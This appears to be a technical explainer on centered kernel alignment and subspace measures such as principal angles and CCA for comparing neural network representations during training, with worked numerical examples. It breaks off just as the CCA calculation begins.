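# Centered kernel alignment and subspace metrics for comparing neural network representations during training

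## Measuring how a network's representations change during training

Each layer of a neural network contains many neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Together, a layer's activations are its representation of the input, so a photograph of a dog might become 512 numbers. Training changes these representations by adjusting the network's weights, which set how strongly each neuron responds to the layer before it. To measure the change, researchers save copies of the weights during training (checkpoints), feed the same inputs to two of them, and compute a score comparing the resulting representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two representations arrange the inputs relative to one another. Subspace measures, the best known of which come from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), score how much two representations use the same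 directions.

Researchers use both centered kernel alignment and subspace metrics to study when a layer's representations stop changing much, whether two training runs produce similar representations, and which layers change during finetuning (further training of a trained model on a narrower task). The two types of metric can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of checkpoints.

### The activation matrix

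When a network processes n inputs, the outputs of the p neurons in one layer form an n × p activation matrix X. Each row is the layer's response to one input, and each column is one neuron's response to all n inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron's representation as its column. The rows are points in neuron space, which has one axis per neuron. The columns are vectors in example space, which has one axis per input, and the layer is the subspace these vectors span.

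Two activation matrices are comparable only if their rows hold the same inputs in the same order, though the number of columns may differ. Researchers must choose what each row represents, because a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token's vector from each text, *PRISM* (2026) averages the vectors across tokens, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses individual tokens. Scores from studies that define rows differently are not directly comparable, even when the formula is the same.

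Before comparing anything, one normally centers the columns, subtracting from each neuron its own average over the inputs. A neuron that puts out roughly 100 for everything would otherwise dominate the arithmetic while distinguishing nothing. As *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes, centering also makes a score indifferent to any constant shift of the whole representation. Here is a layer with two neurons and four inputs, before and after:

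| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centered | Neuron 2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the centered matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. This gives a list of directions, sorted by how much the inputs vary along each. Each direction has a set of neuron weights (a column of V), a pattern across the inputs (a column of U) and a singular value σ, whose square is proportional to the variance along that direction. In the example, the first direction weights the two neurons equally, separates A from B and has σ² = 36. The second takes the difference between the neurons, separates C from D and has σ² = 4. The first therefore accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%, and neither lines up with a single neuron.

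Li and colleagues condense such a list of variance shares into an effective rank, the exponential of the shares' entropy. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an effective rank of about 1.38, and two equal shares give 2. The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most useful. The language model OLMo-2 7B scored 0.970 on a set of multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.966 with the ten highest-variance directions of its representation removed, and 0.155 with only those ten kept.

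### What loss and accuracy leave out

Training is usually measured by the loss (the penalty that training reduces) and accuracy (the share of answers the network gets right). Both depend only on the network's outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference, but that whether their representations are alike can't be inferred from similar behavior.

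A network's representations can keep changing while its training loss is nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training chosen in advance. In all 20 runs, the networks already had every training example right, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same stretch, accuracy on held-out examples climbed from zero to above 90%, and the share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Held-out accuracy lagged behind the change in the features. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training examples, reached 90% more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. This is a toy task, and the optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient, so the weights can keep moving on a flat loss.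 *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network trained with the same family of updates, the directions to which the network is most sensitive come to match exactly those that determine the labels, while the loss stays within 1% of its initial value. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) had already looked for measures of progress that change while loss and accuracy both appear flat.

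*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) provides the best evidence for a language model of realistic size. Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of training and identified the 5% of neurons that respond most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar. Sixteen of these pieces dictate a next token, and the loss at those tokens reached its floor within the first 4% of training. But the sets of neurons for all 169 pieces kept changing until the last checkpoint. Near the end, about 30% of a typical set still changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, not counting changes due to measurement noise. By then, removing the neurons that had mattered at the 4% mark did not do detectably more damage than removing a random set.

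A loss curve is also a poor guide to when representations change. In the OLMo and Pythia models that Li and colleagues studied, loss fell almost steadily while the effective rank of the representation collapsed, then expanded two- to threefold, then shrank again. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that in networks trained on tasks about the positions of cities, the representation stayed largely fixed once formed, while accuracy kept improving.

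### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

Neurons in separately trained networks can't be matched by index, because their numbering depends on the random starting weights. Neuron 17 in one network need not play the same role as neuron 17 in another. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) calls this permutation symmetry the most common type of symmetry in deep learning. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's before merging their weights.

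Most neurons have no counterpart in another network, so reordering one network's neurons is not enough to match it to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts and correlated every neuron with every neuron in the other copies over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other network's neurons, so that only matches between actual neurons counted. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold of 0.5, and in the small one about 4% did. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but no reasonable choice would give most neurons a counterpart.

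Two networks may have similar combinations of neurons even when their individual neurons differ. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy regression problem and plotted the most active neurons of each, which looked quite different. After they extracted each network's main directions and aligned them, the curves from the two networks were almost identical up to sign.

Within a single run, each neuron keeps its number, so one can follow it from checkpoint to checkpoint. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* for the roughly 5% of neurons that have counterparts in other networks, and found that over 80% of them kept that status at later checkpoints. This doesn't establish that the remaining neurons are stable, because Wilam's results show that a neuron can lose its role while keeping its number.

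### Three changes that a score may ignore

A score that compares representations must not depend on certain differences between them, such as the order of the neurons. An invariance is a change to the representation that does not affect the score. Three invariances matter for CKA and the subspace measures, and the centered two-neuron table above can illustrate each.

*Isotropic scaling* multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Doubling the activations moves A from (3, 3) to (6, 6) and C from (1, −1) to (2, −2). All distances double, but A and B remain three times as far apart as C and D.

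An *orthogonal transformation* rotates or reflects the cloud of inputs in neuron space, replacing X with XQ, where QᵀQ = I. Swapping the two neurons is one example. Another is a rotation by 45 degrees, which sends A and B to (4.24, 0) and (−4.24, 0), and C and D to (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41). Before this rotation, both neurons responded to all four inputs. Afterwards, neuron 1 responds only to A and B, and neuron 2 only to C and D, but the distances and angles between inputs are unchanged.

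An *invertible linear transformation* mixes the neurons in a way that a second mixing can undo. It replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Scaling and rotation are special cases, but tripling only neuron 2 in the rotated pair is neither. This moves C and D out to (0, −4.24) and (0, 4.24), so the four inputs form a square and the variance splits 50/50 instead of 90/10. The arrangement of the inputs changes, but no information is lost, because the next layer could divide its weights on neuron 2 by three and produce the same output. The change affects linear CKA but not CCA, and researchers disagree about which behaviour is preferable.

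### Choosing what to compare

The same formulas can compare two layers of one network, two independently trained networks, or two checkpoints of one run, but the metric needs different properties in each case. Two layers of one network may have different widths, and their neurons have no one-to-one correspondence. Two independently trained networks may have equal widths, but the order of their neurons is arbitrary. A metric for either comparison must at least ignore the order of the neurons. Between checkpoints of one run, the neurons do correspond, so a rotation is a real change that training made to the layer. CKA does not detect this change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that if finetuning only rotated a representation, CKA would stay near 1.0 however far each input's vector had turned from its old position.

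*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compares CKA with measures that track each input's own vector, and concludes from the difference that much of the movement of the representations roughly preserves the geometry of the inputs.

A series of checkpoints also needs a reference, and there are three usual choices. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model measures net drift, so a layer that moved away and came back would score as unchanged. This is the natural choice for finetuning, where the starting model is a finished network that is itself of interest. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, finetuned small language models to answer questions about who did what to whom, and compared the model at every epoch (one pass through the training data) with the pre-trained model. CKA in the deeper layers fell to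 between 0.25 and 0.49, while the early layers stayed stable.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one measures how fast representations change, but the result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Wilam's were 5,000 steps apart at one point in training and 91,000 at another, so Wilam measured every rate over a fixed number of steps. Interpreting the result also requires a baseline for no change. Two draws of prompts run through the same checkpoint gave sets of neurons that overlapped by only 0.84, so an apparent turnover of 16% can appear even when the network hasn't changed.

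CKA scores depend heavily on which checkpoint is used as the reference. In *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026), one image encoder's CKA with its initial state had fallen to 0.46 after 50,000 steps, but neighbouring checkpoints from step 30,000 onward scored above 0.95. The first score suggests a large change and the second very little, but both are correct because they cover different intervals. The changes between neighbouring checkpoints can't be added up to get the total change, since some may cancel out. In OpenCoder, for example, 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it.

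Comparing a layer during training with the same layer in the final model measures convergence, or how close the layer is to its final state. Raghu and colleagues used this comparison to show that layers near the input generally settle first. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) applied it to the Pythia language models using CKA. A fifth of the way through training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an average CKA of 0.8 in its feed-forward layers and 0.7 in its attention layers, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. The similarity always reaches exactly 1 at the end of training, because the final model is then compared with itself, so a rise towards 1 near the end is weak evidence that the network has stopped changing.

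### From matching layers to tracking small changes

CKA was introduced for a coarser task than most measurements of change during training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starts and tested whether each layer of one network was most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the CCA-based scores. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls CKA a standard tool for analysing how training changes language models, but those changes are often slight. *PRISM* reports a CKA of about 1.0 at every layer across a stage of reinforcement learning that improved benchmark results. The paper interprets this as the stage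 leaving the geometry intact, though CKA could also have missed whatever did change. One criticism of CKA is that the score is too noisy to follow fine-grained changes in finetuning. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) raises a different one, that CKA seems to capture the general trend across epochs but "lacks the resolution" to show how individual features evolve. Noise makes the score change when only the sample of inputs has changed, whereas poor resolution leaves it the same when the representation has changed. A score can have either fault and still pick the right layer out of a whole network.

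## How centered kernel alignment is computed

CKA starts from two activation matrices for the same n inputs, X with p₁ columns and Y with p₂ columns. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each representation, then compares the two sets of similarities without matching individual neurons across the representations.

### From activations to a score

The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of rows of X, and L = YYᵀ does the same for Y. Both matrices are n × n regardless of how many neurons each layer has, so their entries correspond one to one.

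In the four-input layer from the earlier table, A has raw activations (8, 6) and B has (2, 0). Their dot product is 8 × 2 + 6 × 0 = 16, and A's with itself is 100. All the entries of K are positive, because the neurons put out positive numbers for nearly everything. To remove this shared component, one multiplies K on both sides by H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an n × n matrix of ones. The product HKH takes each entry of K, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. For A with itself this gives 100 − 58 − 58 + 34 = 18, and for A with B it gives 16 − 58 − 10 + 34 = −18. The full result is:

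| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

These are also the dot products of the centered activations, (3, 3) for A and (−3, −3) for B, so centering the neurons first gives the same result as centering the Gram matrix afterwards. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that centering both the rows and the columns leaves the distance between every pair of inputs unchanged. Centering only the rows or only the columns does not preserve these distances.

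The next step is to multiply the two centered Gram matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is a compact way of writing the sum of products. HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling X quadruples it, so CKA divides by each representation's HSIC with itself:

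CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, and some definitions leave it out, including the one in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose Y is the stretched version of the four-input layer, in which C and D have moved as far from the centre as A and B. Its centered Gram matrix has 18 and −18 where the table has 2 and −2. The products of matching entries add up to 1,440, and the squared entries of the two matrices add up to 1,312 and 2,592, so CKA is 1,440 / √(1,312 × 2,592), or 0.78. The stretched version was also rotated by 45 degrees, but this doesn't affect CKA, because replacing X with XQ gives XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ.

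CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices when each is written as a list of n² numbers. In the example, this angle is about 39 degrees. CKA reaches 1 only when one centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, meaning that the inputs form the same shape in both representations, up to size, rotation and reflection. Cosines change slowly near 1, so the matrices can differ visibly even when CKA is nearly 1. An angle of 8 degrees still gives 0.99.

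### The same number from the neurons' side

Linear CKA doesn't require the n × n matrices at all. A trace stays the same when the last factor in a product moves to the front. For centered X and Y,

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = tr((YᵀX)(YᵀX)ᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Applying the same step to the two terms in the denominator gives the feature form:

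CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, so CKA can't be negative. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of a neuron in Y and a neuron in X, equal to their covariance times n − 1. CKA is therefore 0 only when every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other.

When each representation has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. Let three inputs give x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = (−1, −1, 2), both of which already average zero. Then yᵀx = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, xᵀx = 2 and yᵀy = 6, so CKA = 3² / (2 × 6) = 9/12 = 0.75. The correlation between x and y is 3/√12, or about 0.87, and its square is also 0.75. Squaring discards the sign, so a neuron and its exact negative have a CKA of 1. It also lowers intermediate values, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes a CKA of 0.25.

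With many neurons, the numerator of linear CKA is a sum of squared covariances, so neurons with large variance count for more. Josse and Holmes (2013) point out in *Tests of independence and Beyond* that scaling every column to unit variance first makes the numerator a sum of squared correlations. Two studies that both report linear CKA may therefore have computed different quantities if only one standardised its neurons.

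The shape of the matrices determines which form takes less computation. Computing the two Gram matrices takes about n²(p₁ + p₂) multiplications, and computing the three matrices of the feature form takes about n(p₁p₂ + p₁² + p₂²). For two layers of equal width p, the feature form takes fewer multiplications once n exceeds roughly 1.5p. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers on 75,804 tokens. A Gram matrix for that many rows has 5.7 billion entries, whereas the feature form for a 512-neuron layer uses matrices with 262,144 entries. Layers in convolutional image networks often have more neurons than the test set has inputs, in which case the Gram form takes less computation. For very large layers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) averages HSIC over small batches of inputs, using an estimator that corrects for the batch size.

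### The RBF kernel

The dot product is only one way to score the similarity of two inputs. A kernel is any function that does this job and behaves like a dot product in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two inputs with identical activations and falls towards 0 as their activations move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so doubling all activations leaves the score unchanged. At a fraction of 0.8, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. At 0.4 the similarity is 0.04, and at 0.2 it is practically zero, so only close neighbours matter. RBF CKA has no feature form, so it requires building the n × n matrices.

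On image networks, the choice of kernel made little difference unless the bandwidth was very small. RBF CKA identified the corresponding layer as often as linear CKA at a bandwidth fraction of 0.8, and 99.1% of the time at 0.4, but only 80.6% of the time at 0.2.

Alvarez explains why CKA with a wide Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same score as linear CKA. When the bandwidth σ is large, the exponent is small and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u, so the kernel is approximately a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the constant and turns the squared distances into dot products, which leaves the linear Gram matrix. The gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to (ρ/σ)², where σ is in units of the median distance and ρ is the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median. A single outlier makes ρ large, and the scores then agree only at a much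 wider bandwidth.

### Where the index came from

Statisticians used the formula for linear CKA decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. Yves Escoufier introduced it in the 1970s as the RV coefficient, for comparing two tables of measurements on the same objects. Josse and Holmes describe its use in food science, where one table might hold tasters' ratings of a set of wines and the other the wines' chemical measurements. They complain that this literature contains repeated rediscoveries and that later work on kernels overlooked the RV coefficient.

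Nello Cristianini and colleagues originally proposed kernel alignment in 2001 as a way to judge whether a kernel suits a task. It is the cosine between two uncentered Gram matrices, one computed from the kernel and the other from the correct labels. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) separately introduced HSIC, a measure of whether two sets of variables are independent. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) then added centering to kernel alignment in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*.

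They argue for centering with a toy problem that has two clusters of points, one at (−1, 0) and one at (1, 0), each with its own label. A straight line separates the clusters perfectly, so a kernel built from the points' positions should align fully with the labels. With their kernel, a dot product plus 1, uncentered alignment is 0.71 when the clusters are equally large and approaches 1 only as one cluster's share of the points approaches zero. Centered alignment is 1 whatever the clusters' relative sizes. They also measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy across kernels on five real datasets. On four of them, both versions of alignment correlated strongly with accuracy, but on a gene-sequence dataset called Splice, the correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without.

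Neuroscientists arrived at nearly the same method for comparing brains with models. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. Researchers record responses to a set of stimuli, tabulate how dissimilar each pair of responses is, and correlate the table with one from another brain region, another species or a computer model. *Representational geometry* explains that this avoids having to decide which voxel of a brain scan corresponds to which unit of a model. The original version differed from CKA in that, according to Klabunde and colleagues, it used Pearson correlation to compare responses and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the tables.

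*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA is identical to linear CKA when it uses squared distances, centers the distance matrices and compares them with cosine similarity. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. Centering removes the first two terms, because one is constant along each row and the other along each column, and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. Both matrices being compared have this factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine similarity. Without centering, the scores are too high. Williams gives an example of three stimuli for which CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about 1/3, the lowest uncentered score possible for three points in a plane.

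### Choices that language models force

Which layers look alike can depend on whether each row represents a whole text or a single token. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) used CKA to pick layers to fuse in three language models, then measured the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of the compressed models. Averaging over tokens gave better results for Qwen2.5-7B (26.7, against 36.8 with every token as a row) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (35.3 against 41.2). For Mistral-7B, using every token was better (29.9 against 32.2). In Mistral, 5% of the token positions carried 68% of the variance across positions, compared with about 15% in the other two models, and averaging blurs those positions. This explains Mistral's result, but not why using every token did worse in the other models.

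Where in the layer representations are measured also matters. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process a token in alternating attention and feed-forward steps and add each step's output to a running total called the residual stream. Kornblith and colleagues repeated their layer-matching test on ten transformer translation models, measuring at four points around each step. The table shows how often the correct layer out of 12 was identified with each score. The CCA score here is the mean of the squared canonical correlations.

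| Activations taken after | Linear CKA | RBF CKA (0.4) | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 78.6% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Scaling of each neuron | 95.6% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| Attention or feed-forward step | 86.0% | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| Addition to the residual stream | 73.6% | 98.1% | 95.2% |

Linear CKA does not have the overwhelming lead on transformers that it had on image networks. CCA beat it at three of the four points, and linear CKA did worst in the residual stream, where many language model studies take their activations. The RBF kernel did much better there, so the choice of kernel matters more for transformers than it did for image networks.

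Measuring CKA at several points in the same block helps locate a change. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) used CKA to compare a language model's residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs before and after reinforcement learning. CKA followed a similar pattern across the layers for all three, but it was consistently lower for the feed-forward outputs than for the attention outputs. The paper interprets this as a sign that training changed the feed-forward parts somewhat more. However, both parts receive the already altered residual stream as input, so a low score in one layer may come from changes in earlier layers.

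CKA scores also depend on the input texts. *The Reasoning Trap*, for instance, computed its module-level scores on tool-reasoning inputs, and the same models could score differently on ordinary prose. A large difference in topic or format between texts can dominate both Gram matrices and keep CKA high while finer distinctions change. Kornblith and colleagues tested for a related effect in image networks by computing CKA within each class of images and averaging, and the results were similar to those from all images together. A finetuning study would need its own version of that check. The rows also stop matching if each checkpoint generates its own continuation, because row 50 of X and row 50 of Y may then belong to different words.

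### Building and reading a heatmap

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers and display the scores as a heatmap, where the cell in row i and column j holds the score between layer i and layer j. For a single network, the heatmap is symmetric and its diagonal is 1 because each layer is compared with itself. When the rows and columns come from two different networks, the heatmap need not be symmetric or have a diagonal of 1, and high scores on the diagonal mean that corresponding layers have similar representations.

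Nguyen and colleagues found two recurring patterns in heatmaps of CKA between layers of image networks. Smaller networks show a checkerboard, because activations taken after a residual addition resemble one another more than they resemble those inside a block. Very wide or deep networks show a large bright square covering many consecutive layers. Nguyen and colleagues traced the square to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance and passes almost unchanged from layer to layer. When they removed that direction, the square nearly disappeared. A bright square sometimes also marks layers that add little to accuracy. In a network that Kornblith and colleagues made eight times deeper than their standard one, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last, and the accuracy of classifiers fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway through.

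The edges of such squares suggest where processing changes. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measures the distance between neighbouring rows of the grid and treats a peak as a boundary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also looks for boundaries in CKA heatmaps, but it computes CKA over vocabulary directions instead of inputs and checks the boundaries against four other measurements before choosing a range of layers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes a second grid from the cosine between each token's vectors in the two layers. Unlike CKA, that cosine is sensitive to rotation.

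A heatmap for a single layer, with checkpoints on both axes, shows how the layer's representation changes during training. The row for the starting model shows the net drift, the row for the final model shows convergence, and the cells just off the diagonal show the change between neighbouring checkpoints. A bright square marks a period in which the representation barely changed, and a sharp edge marks a sudden change. Slow, steady drift appears as a bright diagonal band that fades towards the corners.

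The colour scale can create or hide any of these patterns. If every score in a finetuning run lies between 0.97 and 1, a scale from 0 to 1 makes the plot look uniform, while a scale from 0.97 to 1 shows strong contrasts, some of which may be sampling error.

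## How subspace measures are computed

A subspace contains every vector one can build by scaling and adding a few given vectors. For example, two vectors that point in different directions give a plane through the origin. Subspace measures compare only which directions two representations occupy and ignore how far the inputs spread along each direction.

### Principal angles

One angle describes the relative orientation of two lines, but two k-dimensional subspaces need k principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the two closest vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) traces the idea to Camille Jordan in 1875.

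Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, developed the standard way to compute the angles:

1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace (vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another) and make these vectors the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_B.
2. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Take the arccosine of each one: θᵢ = arccos(σᵢ).

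In three dimensions, let A be the horizontal plane, with basis vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let B be the same plane tilted by 60° about the first axis. One orthonormal basis for B is (0.71, 0.35, 0.61) and (0.71, −0.35, −0.61). The rows of Q_AᵀQ_B are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.35, −0.35), and its singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. Matching the basis vectors one by one would give 45° and 69°, even though both planes contain (1, 0, 0). A different orthonormal basis for B would change the matrix but not its singular values.

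Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so one of these angles had to be zero. Zhu and Knyazev's results imply that subspaces of dimension k and l in a p-dimensional space have at least k + l − p angles of zero. Two 300-dimensional subspaces of a 512-neuron layer therefore share at least 88 directions, regardless of what the network has learned.

Principal angles are always listed in increasing order, which makes plots of them easy to misread. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared language models' weights before and after finetuning. They describe the angles as starting at 25–30° for the leading singular vectors and rising towards 90° in the tail. But the ordering alone makes the angles rise, and the smallest angle need not involve the leading singular vector, so the curve can't show which singular vectors turned.

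Rounding affects small angles most because the cosine is nearly flat around 0°. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is the cosine of 0.02°, so smaller nonzero angles can't be distinguished by their cosines. Rounding can also push a singular value slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined, so Jin and colleagues cap the values at 1.

### From a list of angles to one score

Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, prove that any distance between two k-dimensional subspaces that stays the same when both rotate together must be a function of their principal angles. Many functions qualify, and studies differ in which they use. The simplest is the mean squared cosine:

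(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖²_F / k

It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Computing the right-hand side doesn't require singular values. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses it to compare the weight changes that different finetuning methods produce.

The Grassmann distance is √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), with the angles in radians. It is the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other through the space of all k-dimensional subspaces. Its maximum is √k · π/2, as *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (2025) notes, so distances computed at different k are comparable only after each is divided by its maximum.

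The normalised overlap extends the mean squared cosine to subspaces of different dimensions. It became common in finetuning research through *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation. This method freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension r is the adapter's rank. To compare an adapter of rank 8 with one of rank 64, the paper takes the top i directions of one and the top j of the other and computes

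φ = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖²_F / min(i, j)

The overlap φ is 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, even though the two differ. Let d be the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the angles, and let m = min(i, j). Then φ = 1 − d²/m, which the paper's appendix misprints as (1 − d²)/m. *LoRA* calls d the projection metric, while Ye and Lim call it the chordal distance and use "projection" for the sine of the largest angle.

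Different summaries can rank the same pairs of subspaces differently. The table compares the two planes from the earlier example with a second pair, which lies in a space of four or more dimensions and has two angles of 37.8°.

| Summary | Angles of 0° and 60° | Angles of 37.8° and 37.8° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Mean angle | 30° | 37.8° |
| Largest angle | 60° | 37.8° |
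| Grassmann distance | 1.05 | 0.93 |

The mean squared cosine does not distinguish the two pairs. The planes that share a direction are closer together than the other pair by mean angle, but further apart by Grassmann distance, which squares the angles.

The same problem arises in trained networks. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) trained a small network on a series of digit-recognition tasks and tracked the subspace in which later training could most harm its performance on the first task. After four more tasks, the mean angle from the original subspace was 25.9°, but individual directions had turned by as much as 83°. The mean alone would hide these large rotations, while the maximum alone would suggest that the whole subspace had changed almost completely. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports the median angle for each layer, but a median would be the same whether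 the largest angle was 40° or 83°.

### Example space and neuron space

The columns of an n × p activation matrix span a subspace of example space, and its rows span a subspace of neuron space. The formulas for principal angles apply to both, but the results mean different things.

CCA and its variants compare subspaces of example space, so they require the same inputs for both representations but no correspondence between neurons. Measures based on angles between principal components, probes or weight matrices usually compare subspaces of neuron space. These can use different inputs or none, but each axis must represent the same neuron in both representations.

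Suppose two networks are identical except for how their neurons are numbered, and each has a layer of three neurons, one of which always outputs zero. In one network, neurons 1 and 2 produce the activation patterns a and b over the inputs, and in the other, neurons 2 and 3 do. Both layers span a and b in example space, so both principal angles are 0°. In neuron space, one layer occupies axes 1 and 2 and the other axes 2 and 3, so the angles are 0° and 90°.

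The opposite can happen within one training run if neurons 1 and 2 stay active but take on new patterns uncorrelated with a and b. Both angles are then 0° in neuron space and 90° in example space.

Checkpoints from one run share neuron coordinates, but networks with different random starts don't. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) measured neuron-space angles between BERT language models. The angles were around 60° for models that started from the same weights but trained on slightly different data, and above 80° for models that trained on the same data from different random starts. The paper concludes that initial conditions affect representation learning more than minor differences in the data do. This doesn't follow from the angles alone, because different random starts also lead to different neuron coordinates. Angles near 90° could appear even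 if the models' representations differed only in the order of their neurons.

The name of a measure doesn't always show which space a study uses. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reports CCA scores for the matrices A and B of LoRA adapters, without running any inputs through the model. It uses CCA because A and B are not unique. For any invertible matrix C, replacing B with BC and A with C⁻¹A leaves their product unchanged, so a useful score must not depend on C. The CCA formula is the same as that of the normalised overlap in *LoRA*.

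### Canonical correlation analysis

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlations in 1936. CCA takes a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then repeats this with sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For centered matrices X and Y, the calculation is:

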